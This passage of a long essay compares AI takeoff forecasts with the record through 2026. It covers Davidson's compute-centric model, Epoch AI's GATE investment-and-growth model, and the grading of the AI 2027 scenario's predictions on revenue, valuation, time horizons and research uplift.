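Comparing two systems gives an estimate of how fast the largest training runs grew. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and xAI used about 5 × 10^26 to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is a 25-fold increase in 28 months, or about fourfold a year. If the ratio between the two figures is wrong by a factor of two in either direction, annual growth was between 3.0x and 5.4x.

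Multiplying this by the 2.2x to 5x annual growth in software efficiency gives effective compute growth of 9x to 20x a year. The upper end is probably too high, because Kwa pairs his fivefold figure with slower growth in compute. Estimates that treat the two inputs together range from 8.6x to 13x.

Davidson's path was much slower, averaging 2.8x growth a year from 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022 to 10^32 in about 2039. If effective compute grew 8.6x to 13x a year from GPT-4's level, it would pass 10^32 in 2029 or 2030, about a decade earlier. Counting the software gains between 2020 and 2023 would bring the date forward by another year or two.

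| Quantity | Davidson's assumption or path | Record since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute in the largest run | 2.8x a year on average to 2039 (implied) | 8.6x to 13x a year |
| Spending on the largest run | about 2x a year before wake-up, about 3x after | about 2.8x a year (implied) |
| FLOP per dollar | doubles every 3 years just after wake-up | doubled about every 2 years until early 2026 (implied) |
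| Software efficiency | doubles every 2.5 years, or 1.3x a year | 2.2x to 5x a year |

The spending figure in the last column is fourfold compute growth divided by the fall in the price of compute, which Todd puts at about 30% a year. The result is close to Davidson's rate for the years after wake-up. Scott Alexander reported on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that wake-up comes around 2034 in the model, which he already thought far too late in 2023. But spending on the largest runs had also grown about threefold a year in the decade before 2023, so the model's starting rate was too low, and the recent growth is poor evidence that investors suddenly changed their behaviour.

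Davidson's larger error was to underestimate how fast software efficiency would improve, a possibility he had flagged. Most measurements available to him showed algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years. He followed Cotra in assuming 2.5 years because he expected progress towards fully general AI to be slower, and wrote that a shorter doubling time would bring full automation forward by two to five years. Part of the measured gain since then may be a one-off from reasoning models, but even the lowest estimate of the rate of improvement is well above the rate he assumed.

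Both errors are in the inputs Davidson chose for the years before AI does much research. The record does not yet show whether his feedback loop is too strong, too weak or about right, because in his projection it has little effect until the late 2030s.

### Why the central prediction is hard to score

The model mainly predicts the time between two levels of automation, and there is no agreed way to measure either level. Davidson counts a task as automated if organisations could profitably hand it to AI within a year of making it a priority, and if there is enough compute to replace everyone doing it. The definition therefore covers work that AI could do but doesn't yet do. It also depends on a fixed list of tasks from 2020, although the economy keeps adding new ones. Davidson acknowledges that the percentage of tasks automated would be hard to measure.

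AI companies' revenue gives one rough estimate of the share of cognitive tasks that AI has automated. About half of the world's $100 trillion output goes to labour, so by Davidson's arithmetic, AI that had automated 1% of cognitive tasks would add about $0.5 trillion a year. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $105 billion, which corresponds to about 0.2%. This estimate leaves out other companies, the value customers get beyond what they pay, and tasks that firms could automate but haven't.

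Estimates of automation based on productivity are much higher for AI research. If automation alone produced Greenblatt's estimated labour gain of 1.6x at Anthropic, the formula 1/(1−f) implies that AI was doing 38% of the work in April 2026. The staff's figure of 4x implies 75%. AI can also speed people up on tasks that it can't take over, so neither percentage measures automation in Davidson's sense.

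The model's own estimate is hardly more precise. Its default curve starts automation at 10^30 FLOP and reaches 5% at about 4 × 10^30, 10% at 1.4 × 10^31 and 20% at 10^32. Extending the growth in compute since GPT-4 to October 2026, and allowing for a ten- to hundredfold gain in software efficiency between 2020 and 2023, puts the largest systems between zero and about 10% automation.

In the interactive model, raising growth in effective compute to about 12x a year moves the forecast for full automation from 2040 to 2034. If one also assumes that the systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, the requirement for full automation falls from 10^36 FLOP to about 2 × 10^32, and the date moves to 2028. Assuming 1% or 10% would be about as easy to defend and would give a different date.

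Davidson considered measuring takeoff by economic growth, for example as the time from 5% to 30% growth a year. Anyone could check that, but AI might become very capable long before output responded. On his preferred definition, takeoff begins when AI could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. Even with a good measure of automation, nobody could test the three-year prediction until AI had passed that point and reached full automation.

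### Criticism and Davidson's replies

The automation curve also produces a counterintuitive result. In the model, raising the requirement for full automation a thousandfold, to 10^39 FLOP, makes wake-up come about two and a half years sooner, even though the requirement for 20% automation stays at 10^32 FLOP.

This happens because the code calculates every point on the curve from the requirement for full automation and the gap. It sets the 5% requirement by dividing the full-automation requirement by the gap raised to the power 9.5/7. When the gap widens from 10^4 to 10^7, the 5% requirement falls from about 4 × 10^30 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Investors in the model therefore wake up earlier because the hardest tasks have become harder. If the lower points are held fixed instead, takeoff in this example lasts 11 years, compared with 8.6 in the original.

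Davidson replied that if tasks are bunched together above 20%, they should, other things being equal, be more bunched together below it too. That is a reasonable default, but it puts an assumption about the world into a formula where users are unlikely to notice it. The default curve also conflicts with his own expectation that the step from 1% to 20% automation would be at least roughly as large as the step from 20% to 100%, because the code makes everything below 20% span only a factor of 100.

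Davidson also reached the disputed conclusion that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff means full automation arrives earlier. He reasons that a wider gap makes AI useful for research sooner, so it has longer to help. He found that shortening takeoff by two years delays full automation by three. This follows if only the gap changes, but whatever makes the last tasks hard to automate may also make human labour harder to replace. Widening the gap to 10^7, lowering ρ to −1.25 and removing the option of letting smaller systems think for longer makes takeoff slower and full automation later in the model. Davidson's simulations include correlations between parameters, though he chose these by judgment as well.

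New kinds of work are another difficulty, since automating every task of 2020 wouldn't automate a job invented in 2035. Davidson suggests lowering ρ and including any new tasks in the compute requirement. The user then has to forecast which tasks will exist when full automation arrives, but those tasks depend on the date the model is supposed to predict.

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of a draft thought it close to the best that this kind of analysis could do, but doubted several formulas. The most technical objection was to multiplying hardware by software. Scaling studies found that the error of transformers, the design behind current language models, falls faster with added compute than that of an older design, the LSTM, so the transformers' advantage grows with scale. The reviewer calculated that for this one change of design, going from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP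 would make the true gain about 150 times what the model assumes. Several such changes before full automation would compound the underestimate. This agrees with Gundlach's evidence that algorithmic gains are larger at large scales, and it suggests that the model's dates are too late.

The reviewer's doubts about the gap suggest a slower takeoff. The relevant gap is between the easiest and hardest tasks for AI across the whole economy, but Davidson relied partly on how performance improves within one field, such as the game of Go, or with brain size. Much of his evidence could give only a lower bound, and the reviewer objected that he had averaged those bounds as if they were estimates. At the reviewer's request, the published report illustrates this point with Hans Moravec's landscape of human abilities, in which AI is a rising tide. The report's best guess for the gap is still ten thousand.

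The same review criticised the model for leaving out delays. Software progress can't keep accelerating towards infinity if each improvement takes some minimum time to put to use. Davidson expects the delays to be short within AI research, where improvements don't have to wait for customers or regulators. He still forecasts a takeoff about 30% longer than in the simulations, partly because of delays. He also puts the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year about ten percentage points higher than the simulations do, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump.

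The reviewer also thought that new ways of prompting or structuring language models, such as having them reason in steps, might bring very rapid gains that the model couldn't represent, perhaps even full automation within a few years. Reasoning models brought a jump of this kind in 2024. They also relied heavily on longer thinking, an option that Davidson's best guess left out and that the reviewer had urged him to turn on. Reasoning models have not brought full automation, but on this point the reviewer's expectation fit the record better than the model did.

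Other readers thought the dates were too early. Kannegieter gave Davidson a review with five arguments for later medians, and Davidson encouraged its publication. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander raised a more general suspicion that forecasters adjust their many parameters until the date agrees with prevailing opinion. He was less worried about the length of takeoff, since there was no prevailing opinion for it to match. The reviewer had proposed starting the model in 2012 and comparing its output with the following ten years, which would help with both problems.

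### How Davidson's views have changed

Building the model had already raised Davidson's probability that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would arrive by 2060. He reasoned that AI that merely speeds up research might be much easier to build and would soon lead to AI that can do all the other tasks. He had previously given more weight to the economists' objection that the last 10% of tasks would hold back progress, but he came to think that automating the first 90% would speed up research and attract enough investment to automate the remainder.

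In 2023 Davidson also thought it more likely than not that software progress would keep accelerating after full automation, even without more chips. This was a side issue in his report, which was about the years before full automation. His later work focuses on this possibility and leaves out most of the modelling of investment, hardware and economic output.

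## Epoch's GATE model of investment and economic growth

Davidson used his judgment to set the growth rates of AI investment before and after "wake-up". The Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), which Epoch AI released in March 2025, calculates investment instead. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) combines an automation curve much like Davidson's with a standard model of economic growth, in which output funds chips and research. The model therefore gives a yearly figure for global AI spending, which anyone can compare with company accounts.

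### From spending to output

In GATE, an imaginary decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner, controls the whole world economy. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, hardware research and software research. The planner also splits the world's AI compute between training and running AI systems. The planner aims to maximise the value of people's consumption over all future years, discounted at about 5% a year. By default, the planner knows in advance how much compute it will take to automate every task.

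Software efficiency (S) follows the Jones equation, except that the input is money (I):

growth rate of S = θ · I^λ · S^(−φ)

Here φ has the same role as β, and the defaults are λ = 0.14 and φ = 0.32. The paper gets this low λ by multiplying an estimate of 0.4 for research labour by 0.35, because extra money buys proportionally less extra labour. Doubling the pace of software progress at a given S therefore takes about 140 times as much spending, or about $700 billion a year instead of the $5 billion the paper assumes for 2025. Progress also slows as S approaches a ceiling, which is 10,000 times its 2025 level by default.

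GATE models hardware research with an equation of the same form. Better chips help only when someone buys them, whereas better software gets more out of every chip already installed. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model, considered this distinction critical and knew of no earlier economic model that included it.

Buying chips quickly costs extra, because factories and their suppliers take years to expand. If u is the compute added in a year as a share of the existing stock, the planner pays the ordinary price multiplied by

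((1 + τu)^χ − 1) / (χτu)

with τ = 2 years and χ = 4 by default. Adding 10% to the stock costs 1.3 times the ordinary price, adding 50% costs 3.75 times, and adding 100% costs ten times.

The share of tasks that AI can do, f, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute (C):

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · log(C/C₀) / log(C₁/C₀)

The automated share starts at f₀, which is 10%. It begins to rise when C reaches C₀, about 10^30.5 FLOP, and automation is complete at C₁, 10^36.5 FLOP. C is the effective compute of the largest training run, multiplied by up to about 300 because a system can make up for some missing training by using more computation when it runs. The largest run therefore has to reach about 10^28 FLOP before AI can do more than the initial 10%.

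Output (Y) then depends on labour and capital:

Y = A · N^0.65 · K^0.35

K is ordinary capital, and N combines the work of people and "digital workers" across all tasks. The paper holds productivity, A, constant. As in Davidson's model, the tasks that only people can do limit output (here ρ = −0.65), although by default displaced workers can move freely to those tasks. If AI labour is unlimited on the automated tasks, raising automation from 10% to 30% increases output by about half with no added capital. If that rise in automation took two years, output would grow by 23% a year.

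### The default run

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that GATE's planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. World output then grows by 23% in 2027. Growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do about 30% of tasks, and it exceeds 30% a year once AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70%.

The planner spends this much because the expected gain is large. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI could take over much of their work. A $25 trillion investment could pay for itself if it brought full automation even one year closer.

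The default values also explain how automation can begin so soon. The paper puts the world's AI compute at 10^28 FLOP a year at the start of 2025, 200 times what the largest training run up to then had used. A planner who put all of it into one run would reach the threshold for further automation in about a year without buying any more chips. No real company could do this, because none controls all the world's AI compute.

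New chips speed things up further, but they are very expensive. By the formula above, spending the entire $25 trillion on chips would increase the stock of compute about sixfold in a year. Spending $200 billion, the paper's figure for actual yearly spending, would roughly double it. The planner therefore spends 125 times as much to add about four times as much compute. These figures depend on the size of the starting stock, which is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, according to the paper.

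Potlogea and Ho also tested three optional additions meant to make the results less extreme. The first, the "R&D wedge", makes research seem less productive to the planner than it is, to reflect that AI developers capture only part of its benefits. The second makes investors expect a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks. The third prevents displaced workers from changing tasks. The wedge alone barely changes investment in 2025, but adding investor uncertainty lowers that investment from 24% to about 15% of world output. With all three additions, the economy still grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and by more than 30% a year around full automation.

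Epoch AI (2026) said in a January review of its work that GATE could produce explosive growth with over a fifth of yearly output reinvested in AI, even when it is uncertain how much AI can automate. That share depends on how the user models this uncertainty and which other frictions they include, as the 15% figure shows.

### Spending and growth in 2025 and 2026

After their first-quarter results, the four firms' planned capital spending for 2026 was $725 billion, 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). The shares in the table assume that world output was $110 trillion in 2024, GATE's starting value, and grew by 3% a year.

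| Quantity | Default run | With added frictions | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment as a share of world output | 24% in 2025 | about 15% in 2025 (wedge and uncertainty) | 0.4% in 2025, 0.6% planned for 2026 |
| Growth of world output | 23% in 2027 | 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks (all three) | about 3% a year, the recent average |

The default run's investment in 2025 was about 60 times what the four firms spent, or about 40 times with the wedge and investor uncertainty included. The comparison is rough because the firms' total includes some spending unrelated to AI and leaves out other companies and the chip factories that GATE counts. But even twice the firms' 2026 total would be only a little over 1% of world output that year.

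The growth forecast is for 2027, so it is too early to score, but AI's direct contribution has been small so far. The planned rise in the four firms' capital spending equals about 0.3% of world output, and the $75 billion rise in OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue between January and August 2026 equals less than 0.1%. Even if both increases were entirely additional output, they would add less than half a percentage point to world growth. This estimate excludes any benefit to customers beyond what they paid, but that benefit would have to be enormous to bring growth near 23%.

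However, slow output growth isn't evidence against GATE's automation curve, because the default curve keeps automation at 10% until the largest training runs reach 10^28 FLOP. At the rates of growth in effective compute observed since 2023, they would reach that threshold between about autumn 2026 and the middle of 2027. AI companies' revenue is better evidence, and it suggests that the threshold is too high. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate grew 16-fold between the start of 2025 and August 2026, helped by coding agents that could do work earlier software could not.

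### Why the run and the record differ

Epoch AI never offered the default run as its own forecast. Its documentation describes the results as conditional on the model's assumptions and the numbers as much less reliable than the general patterns. The software sometimes fails to find the true optimum, so Epoch AI advises users to check surprising results by changing the settings slightly. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's launch post, called it unrealistic that the default run immediately assigns a fifth of world output to AI. Potlogea and Ho think growth of 23% in 2027 is extremely unlikely. The economists Benzell and Fradkin, in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, put the chance at about one in a thousand.

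The run shows the best plan for a planner who can redirect the whole world's income. Gross saving is about 27% of world output by the paper's estimate, so investing 24% of output in AI would take nearly all of it. Real investors decide separately, and each needs a return on their own money. The gap between modeled and actual investment is therefore poor evidence about whether AI will eventually automate most work, but it shows that the default planner predicts investors' behavior poorly.

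Doubt about the returns is an obvious explanation for the gap, and the uncertainty setting already cuts the model's investment by over a third. Investors may also expect regulation, special taxes on AI profits, or high costs for automating physical work. Potlogea and Ho list these possibilities and say they can't identify the main one. They still treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That evidence is weak, because the planner's optimum depends on an automation curve that investors may have good reason to doubt. Golub adds that companies also ignore the harm their AI might do to others, so it isn't obvious that they spend too little on research.

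GATE's adjustment costs may also limit investment too little. In the model, the planner can always get more chips by paying more, but a new chip factory takes about two years to begin production. In 2025 no amount of money could have increased the world's stock of AI chips sixfold. The paper acknowledges that electricity and chip manufacturing could limit growth in ways its cost formula misses. Raising χ would only partly fix this, since the planner might still spend heavily and get fewer chips for the money.

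Compute may also automate work differently from the way GATE assumes. Benzell and Fradkin found little justification for the shape of the automation curve and asked where the initial 10% came from. The paper's basis for 10% is that, with the other defaults in place, it roughly reproduces the share of world output spent on computing. But this supports the figure only if the other defaults are right. The two economists also object that automating a task may add little. Software can now transcribe their podcast, but without it they would probably have published no transcript. GATE also uses a single value of ρ for every pair of tasks, so trimming hedges and driving a bus are as hard to substitute for each other as any two steps of the same job.

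Other simplifications would also make output grow too fast. GATE lets AI replace people in physical tasks without robots. *On Not Feeling the AGI* criticises GATE for omitting regulatory, legal and social frictions, which would matter most if there were no takeoff. Golub is mainly concerned that GATE holds ρ constant, although AI that now assists experienced workers might later supervise or replace them. He thinks allowing for this could change many of the model's qualitative predictions.

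Ryan Greenblatt, by contrast, wrote in his review that GATE effectively ignores AI that works faster or better than people, and he called its assumptions on this point fatal. He was also unsure how the model handled falling returns to software research and whether AI could speed up the building of chip factories. When he ran the website's 95th-percentile scenario, takeoff was much less aggressive than in his own median forecast. GATE can therefore greatly overestimate investment in 2025 and still underestimate how fast AI could improve later.

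### What spending data can determine

Spending data can help constrain three groups of GATE's parameters. The first is the starting values, including f₀, which the paper set partly from spending on computing. The second is the assumptions about investors: the discount rate, the R&D wedge and their beliefs about automation. Low investment rules out the default combination, but it can't determine each value separately, because impatient investors and investors who doubt automation may spend the same amount. The third is the adjustment costs, τ and χ, which require data on the price and quantity of chips as well as total spending. Evidence such as the rise in the price of compute in early 2026 would help estimate them.

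None of these parameters measures how strongly AI speeds up AI research. GATE leaves that feedback out. Its research equations depend on money and AI cannot automate research, so AI can speed up research only by first raising the output that pays for it. Potlogea and Ho explain that software efficiency could rise several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew absurdly fast, for example by more than 1,000% a year. They conclude that GATE cannot produce a software intelligence explosion as people usually describe it. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could have such an explosion if r were high enough, and world output might barely change during it.

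Adding automated research to GATE would not make capital spending much more informative about r. Before AI does much of the research, investors might spend the same amount whether r is 0.8 or 1.2, because they can expect to earn money from customers either way. Capital spending figures also don't distinguish a company that runs experiments on its new chips from one that rents them out, although only the first is adding to its research input. Greenblatt objected that GATE has no separate category for the compute used in research experiments, which he thought was larger than the amount used for either training or useful work for customers.

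## The AI 2027 scenario and its grading

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells the story, with dates, of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field, from mid-2025 until late 2027, when its AI systems surpass people at every task. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, Eli Lifland is a forecaster with a strong record, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text for general readers. *AI 2027* tries to predict what real companies would do, whereas GATE calculates what an ideal planner would do. It gives many of its predictions as numbers so that people can check them.

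### How the authors built the scenario

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander lists five research supplements behind the story, which forecast compute, timelines, takeoff, AI systems' goals and security. The compute forecast covers chips, electricity and training runs. The timelines forecast estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, a milestone slightly more demanding than the Automated Coder. The takeoff forecast estimates how quickly research speeds up from there to superintelligence.

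The timelines forecast used two methods. One extrapolated METR's time horizons to a length the forecasters thought sufficient for a superhuman coder. The other estimated when AI would reach the top score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and added time for the skills RE-Bench doesn't test.

AI 2027 expresses AI's effect on research as a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take, so it measures research uplift. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more compute, so if compute grows as before, a multiplier of 1.5 makes overall progress only 1.25 times as fast. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027.

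The authors wrote the story one period at a time rather than deriving it mechanically from the forecasts. They then threw the draft away and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo says they set the takeoff in 2027 because that was his median when they began. By publication his median was 2028, and Lifland's was later still. FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. The authors now say that 2027 was their single most likely year at the time, and that they therefore expected reality would probably be slower than the story.

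The way the scenario was written may have made it even faster. In the discussion of *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review of the early predictions, readers pointed out that a step can finish only a little sooner than expected but can take far longer, so a story in which every step takes its most likely time will usually finish too early. Lifland replied that the authors had also adjusted the story to keep it plausible as a whole, rather than simply picking the most likely event each time.

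### What it predicted

| Date | Quantity | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% |
| Mid-2025 | OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks | 65% |
| June 2025 | Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion |
| End of 2025 | Its annualised revenue | $18 billion |
| Late 2025 | Training compute of its latest public system | 10^27 FLOP |
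| Early 2026 | Research uplift | 1.5x |
| April 2026 | Valuation of the leading company | $1 trillion |
| End of 2026 | Its annualised revenue | $55 billion |
| End of 2026 | Its valuation | $2.5 trillion |
| End of 2026 | Research uplift | 1.9x |
| End of 2026 | 80% time horizon | about three work weeks |

The time horizon comes from the timelines model because the story doesn't include one. The revenue figure is a year-end run rate, while OpenBrain's total income for 2026 is $35 billion. In the scenario, OpenBrain is also building data centres in late 2025 that could support a training run of 10^28 FLOP.

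AI 2027 relies heavily on straight-line extrapolation of compute, algorithms and benchmark scores through the end of 2026. In the scenario, AI-driven research begins to change those trends in 2027, and AI 2027 describes its forecasts as substantially more uncertain from then on. The predictions that can be checked so far mostly test trend extrapolation.

### How the pace multiplier works

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, expressed their results as a pace multiplier. For a value that both the scenario and reality have reached, it is

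pace = time the scenario took to reach the value / time reality took to reach it

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months, so its valuation grew at about a third of the predicted pace. The authors scored valuation at 0.44x. The estimate of a third rises from about 0.32x to 0.48x if the scenario's date is taken as the end of June instead of the beginning.

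Dividing the months from publication to a later event in the scenario by the pace of progress gives a forecast for that event. In the scenario, the takeoff begins about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. At 0.65x the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months, at the end of 2027, and end after 51, in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and research staff to slow, so they adjusted the result with their newer AI Futures Model and arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

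The division assumes that whatever slowed progress in 2025 will slow the takeoff by the same factor. But a late data centre or a low valuation is not evidence about the return to research effort, so the takeoff could start later than in the scenario and still be as fast.

### The grading of February 2026

Using data up to the end of 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the quantitative predictions was about 65% of the scenario's pace. The figure ranged from 58% to 66% depending on how they combined the categories.

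| Category | Result at the end of 2025 | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, against 85% predicted | well behind |
| 80% time horizon | behind the published curve, slightly ahead of the corrected one | 0.66x or 1.04x |
| Revenue | about $20 billion, against $18 billion predicted | about 1.16x (implied) |
| Valuation | $500 billion in October, against June predicted | 0.44x |
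| Research uplift | about the level the authors had assumed for early 2025 | 0.17x |
| Compute | largest training run possibly behind | mostly on pace |

Revenue and valuation together scored 80%, so revenue must have scored about 1.16x if the two counted equally.

The SWE-bench result looks worse than it probably was. The scenario started from 72%, so the best score in mid-2025 was only a fifth of the way to 85%. Survey respondents in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* were also too optimistic, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the actual score was 81%. But OpenAI later audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, ones that AI models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of those problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected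 correct solutions. A system that solved every problem correctly might therefore score only about 84%, unless it had seen the expected answers in training.

The authors' best guess was that nobody had done a substantially larger training run than GPT-4.5's, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but they stressed how little companies disclose. The outside estimate of Grok 4's training compute, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is half the scenario's figure for late 2025.

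They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. Personal-assistant agents appeared in 2025 and struggled to find users, as the scenario predicted, while coding agents spread quickly. They estimated the gap between the top American companies at two months or less, smaller than the three to nine months by which OpenBrain leads its rivals in the scenario.

### Why research uplift scored 17%

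When the authors wrote the scenario, they thought AI was already speeding up research noticeably. METR's trial then found that experienced developers were slower with AI in early 2025. The authors lowered their estimate of the speedup for that period, and by the end of the year it had risen only to about the scenario's starting level. In grading, they compared this revised estimate with the scenario's original path.

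To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.20x to 1.50x over a period, while the revised estimates rose from 1.05x to 1.25x. The final estimate is a sixth of the way from 1.20x to 1.50x, which gives a pace of 17%. But uplift grew by 0.20, which is two thirds of the predicted 0.30.

The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that the uplift category mattered most because it measures how much AI is speeding up its own development. It first reported that uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level. Kokotajlo replied that uplift had grown at about the expected rate from a lower starting point. Lifland added that the 17% score was for the pace of growth, not the level of uplift. He wrote that the pace was 17% "slower", but the rest of his reply makes sense only if it was 17% of the predicted pace. Second Thoughts then corrected its essay.

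The authors have a good case that 17% is too harsh as a measure of growth. But a lower starting point delays the moment when AI contributes enough to accelerate research, so it still counts as a miss. The miss is also uncertain, because every figure in the category is a guess. The AI Futures Project told readers that it really wished it had better estimates.

### The graphing error

The time horizon has two scores because the authors published the wrong curve. Their graph showed METR's measurements and a line rising to a superhuman coder in March 2027. On that line, each doubling of the horizon took 15% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, infinitely many doublings take T/0.15, or about 6.7T, months in total. With a first doubling of four months, the horizon would become infinite after about 27 months.

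Lifland explained that he had produced the line with a simplified formula instead of the timelines model, and had chosen the 15% so that the superhuman coder arrived at roughly the right time. He had meant to replace it with a real run of the model but ran out of time, and nobody checked the line against the model before publication.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (June 2025), titotal found that hardly any of the model's runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027 looked like the published line. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed, apologised and paid titotal a $500 bounty.

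A central run of the model has shorter horizons in 2025 than the published line and catches up by rising more steeply later. The same METR data therefore produced a pace of 0.66x against the published line and 1.04x against the central run. At the end of 2025, nine months after publication, the measured horizon matched the published line's value for about the end of September and the central run's value for about the middle of January 2026.

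The central run is the better test of the model, which predates the data, while the published line better tests what readers had been told. In mid-2025 the newest AI models were right on the published line, which made it look remarkably accurate. They would have been a little above the correct curve, which Lifland considered slight evidence for even shorter timelines than the scenario's.

Both scores also depend on the 80% horizon, which isn't fully independent of the 50% horizon because METR reads both from the same fitted curve. If a model improves only on very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter and the model's 80% horizon can fall.

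### Whether the average means anything

Averaging the categories makes sense if each is a noisy measurement of a single underlying speed. OpenAI's finances suggest that they are not, since its revenue was ahead of the scenario while its valuation grew at less than half the predicted pace. Valuations also move in jumps, when a company raises money. A few months after the grading, Lifland said valuations were about on trend, close to the scenario's $1 trillion for April 2026.

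The average also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 concerned compute, and counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, well above the headline figure. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category because they are mainly uncertain about how much capability a given amount of compute will produce. That is a sensible reason, but averaging by category gives one guess about uplift as much weight as all seven compute predictions together. If there are five categories and they average 62%, the four other than uplift average 73%.

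Averaging the paces also makes forecasts too early when the individual results vary a lot. Revenue's pace was 1.16x and valuation's was 0.44x, for an average of 0.80x. At that average pace, the 21 months before takeoff would take 26 months. At the two separate paces, they would take 18 and 48 months, an average of 33.

Even a perfect average would not show how the quantities depend on one another. Higher revenue can pay for more chips and researchers, but it can't make up for AI that contributes little to research. Uplift and time horizons should count for more than valuation in judging the timing of a takeoff.

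### The regrading of summer 2026

In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note to their grading that raised the overall pace to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's full update in August gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging.

The multiplier is an average over the whole period since April 2025, so a modest rise in it implies a much faster recent pace. At 0.65x, events had progressed about 5.9 months through the scenario by the end of 2025, and at 0.75x they had progressed about 11.3 months by July 2026. The difference is 5.4 months of the scenario in six months of real time, or 0.9x.

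Part of that improvement may come from changes in the grading. The later grading omits the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor SWE-bench result, which would tend to raise the average. It also omits the compute predictions for late 2025, most of which had been on pace, which would tend to lower it. Research uplift is now estimated separately for public and internal AI systems. Removing expired predictions is reasonable when the aim is to measure current speed, but it means that the 65% and 75% figures are not directly comparable.

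The largest miss in the update was public salience, meaning how much attention people pay to AI. The survey the authors had chosen to measure it showed no progress, but they thought AI had clearly become more prominent and wondered whether they should have picked a different measure.

The authors considered the scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate. The section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", was mostly wrong. As far as they could tell, China had not merged its AI projects or committed to a national effort. The story was closer on how far China lagged, putting the gap at six months when the Epoch Capabilities Index suggested about four. At a pace of 0.75x, July 2026 corresponds to March 2026 in the story, so the Chinese effort could simply be late, although political decisions need not follow the pace of benchmarks.

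An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if the 75% pace continued, or in early 2028 at a 60% pace. Kokotajlo gave this method little weight and moved his forecast only one month earlier because of it.

### The predictions for the end of 2026

| Quantity | Prediction | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $55 billion | above $65 billion at the end of July |
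| Valuation of the leading company | $2.5 trillion | about $1.4 trillion sought in September |
| 80% time horizon | about 120 hours | about 4 hours in April |
| Research uplift | 1.9x | about 1.2x in April |

Revenue passed the predicted level five months early. Reuters cited a source who said Anthropic's revenue run rate had topped $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026). Anthropic counts cloud sales more generously than OpenAI does, but Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion too (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, September 2026).

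OpenAI's valuation is behind the scenario's. In September OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters summarised in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026). Lifland has also read the scenario as showing $3 trillion for December. If the scenario's valuation grows steadily from $1 trillion in April to that figure, it passes $1.4 trillion in mid-June. OpenAI's valuation therefore grew at about 0.8 times the scenario's pace, provided that it secured funding at the valuation it sought.

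The prediction of a 120-hour horizon by the end of the year will probably fail by a wide margin. Naam read a horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in April. If that doubled every 3.6 months, the rate in METR's November update, it would reach about 21 hours by year's end, roughly a sixth of the prediction. Reaching 120 hours would have required a doubling every 1.8 months. Even if GPT-6 Astra could finish week-long (40-hour) tasks 80% of the time, its horizon would be a third of the predicted length.

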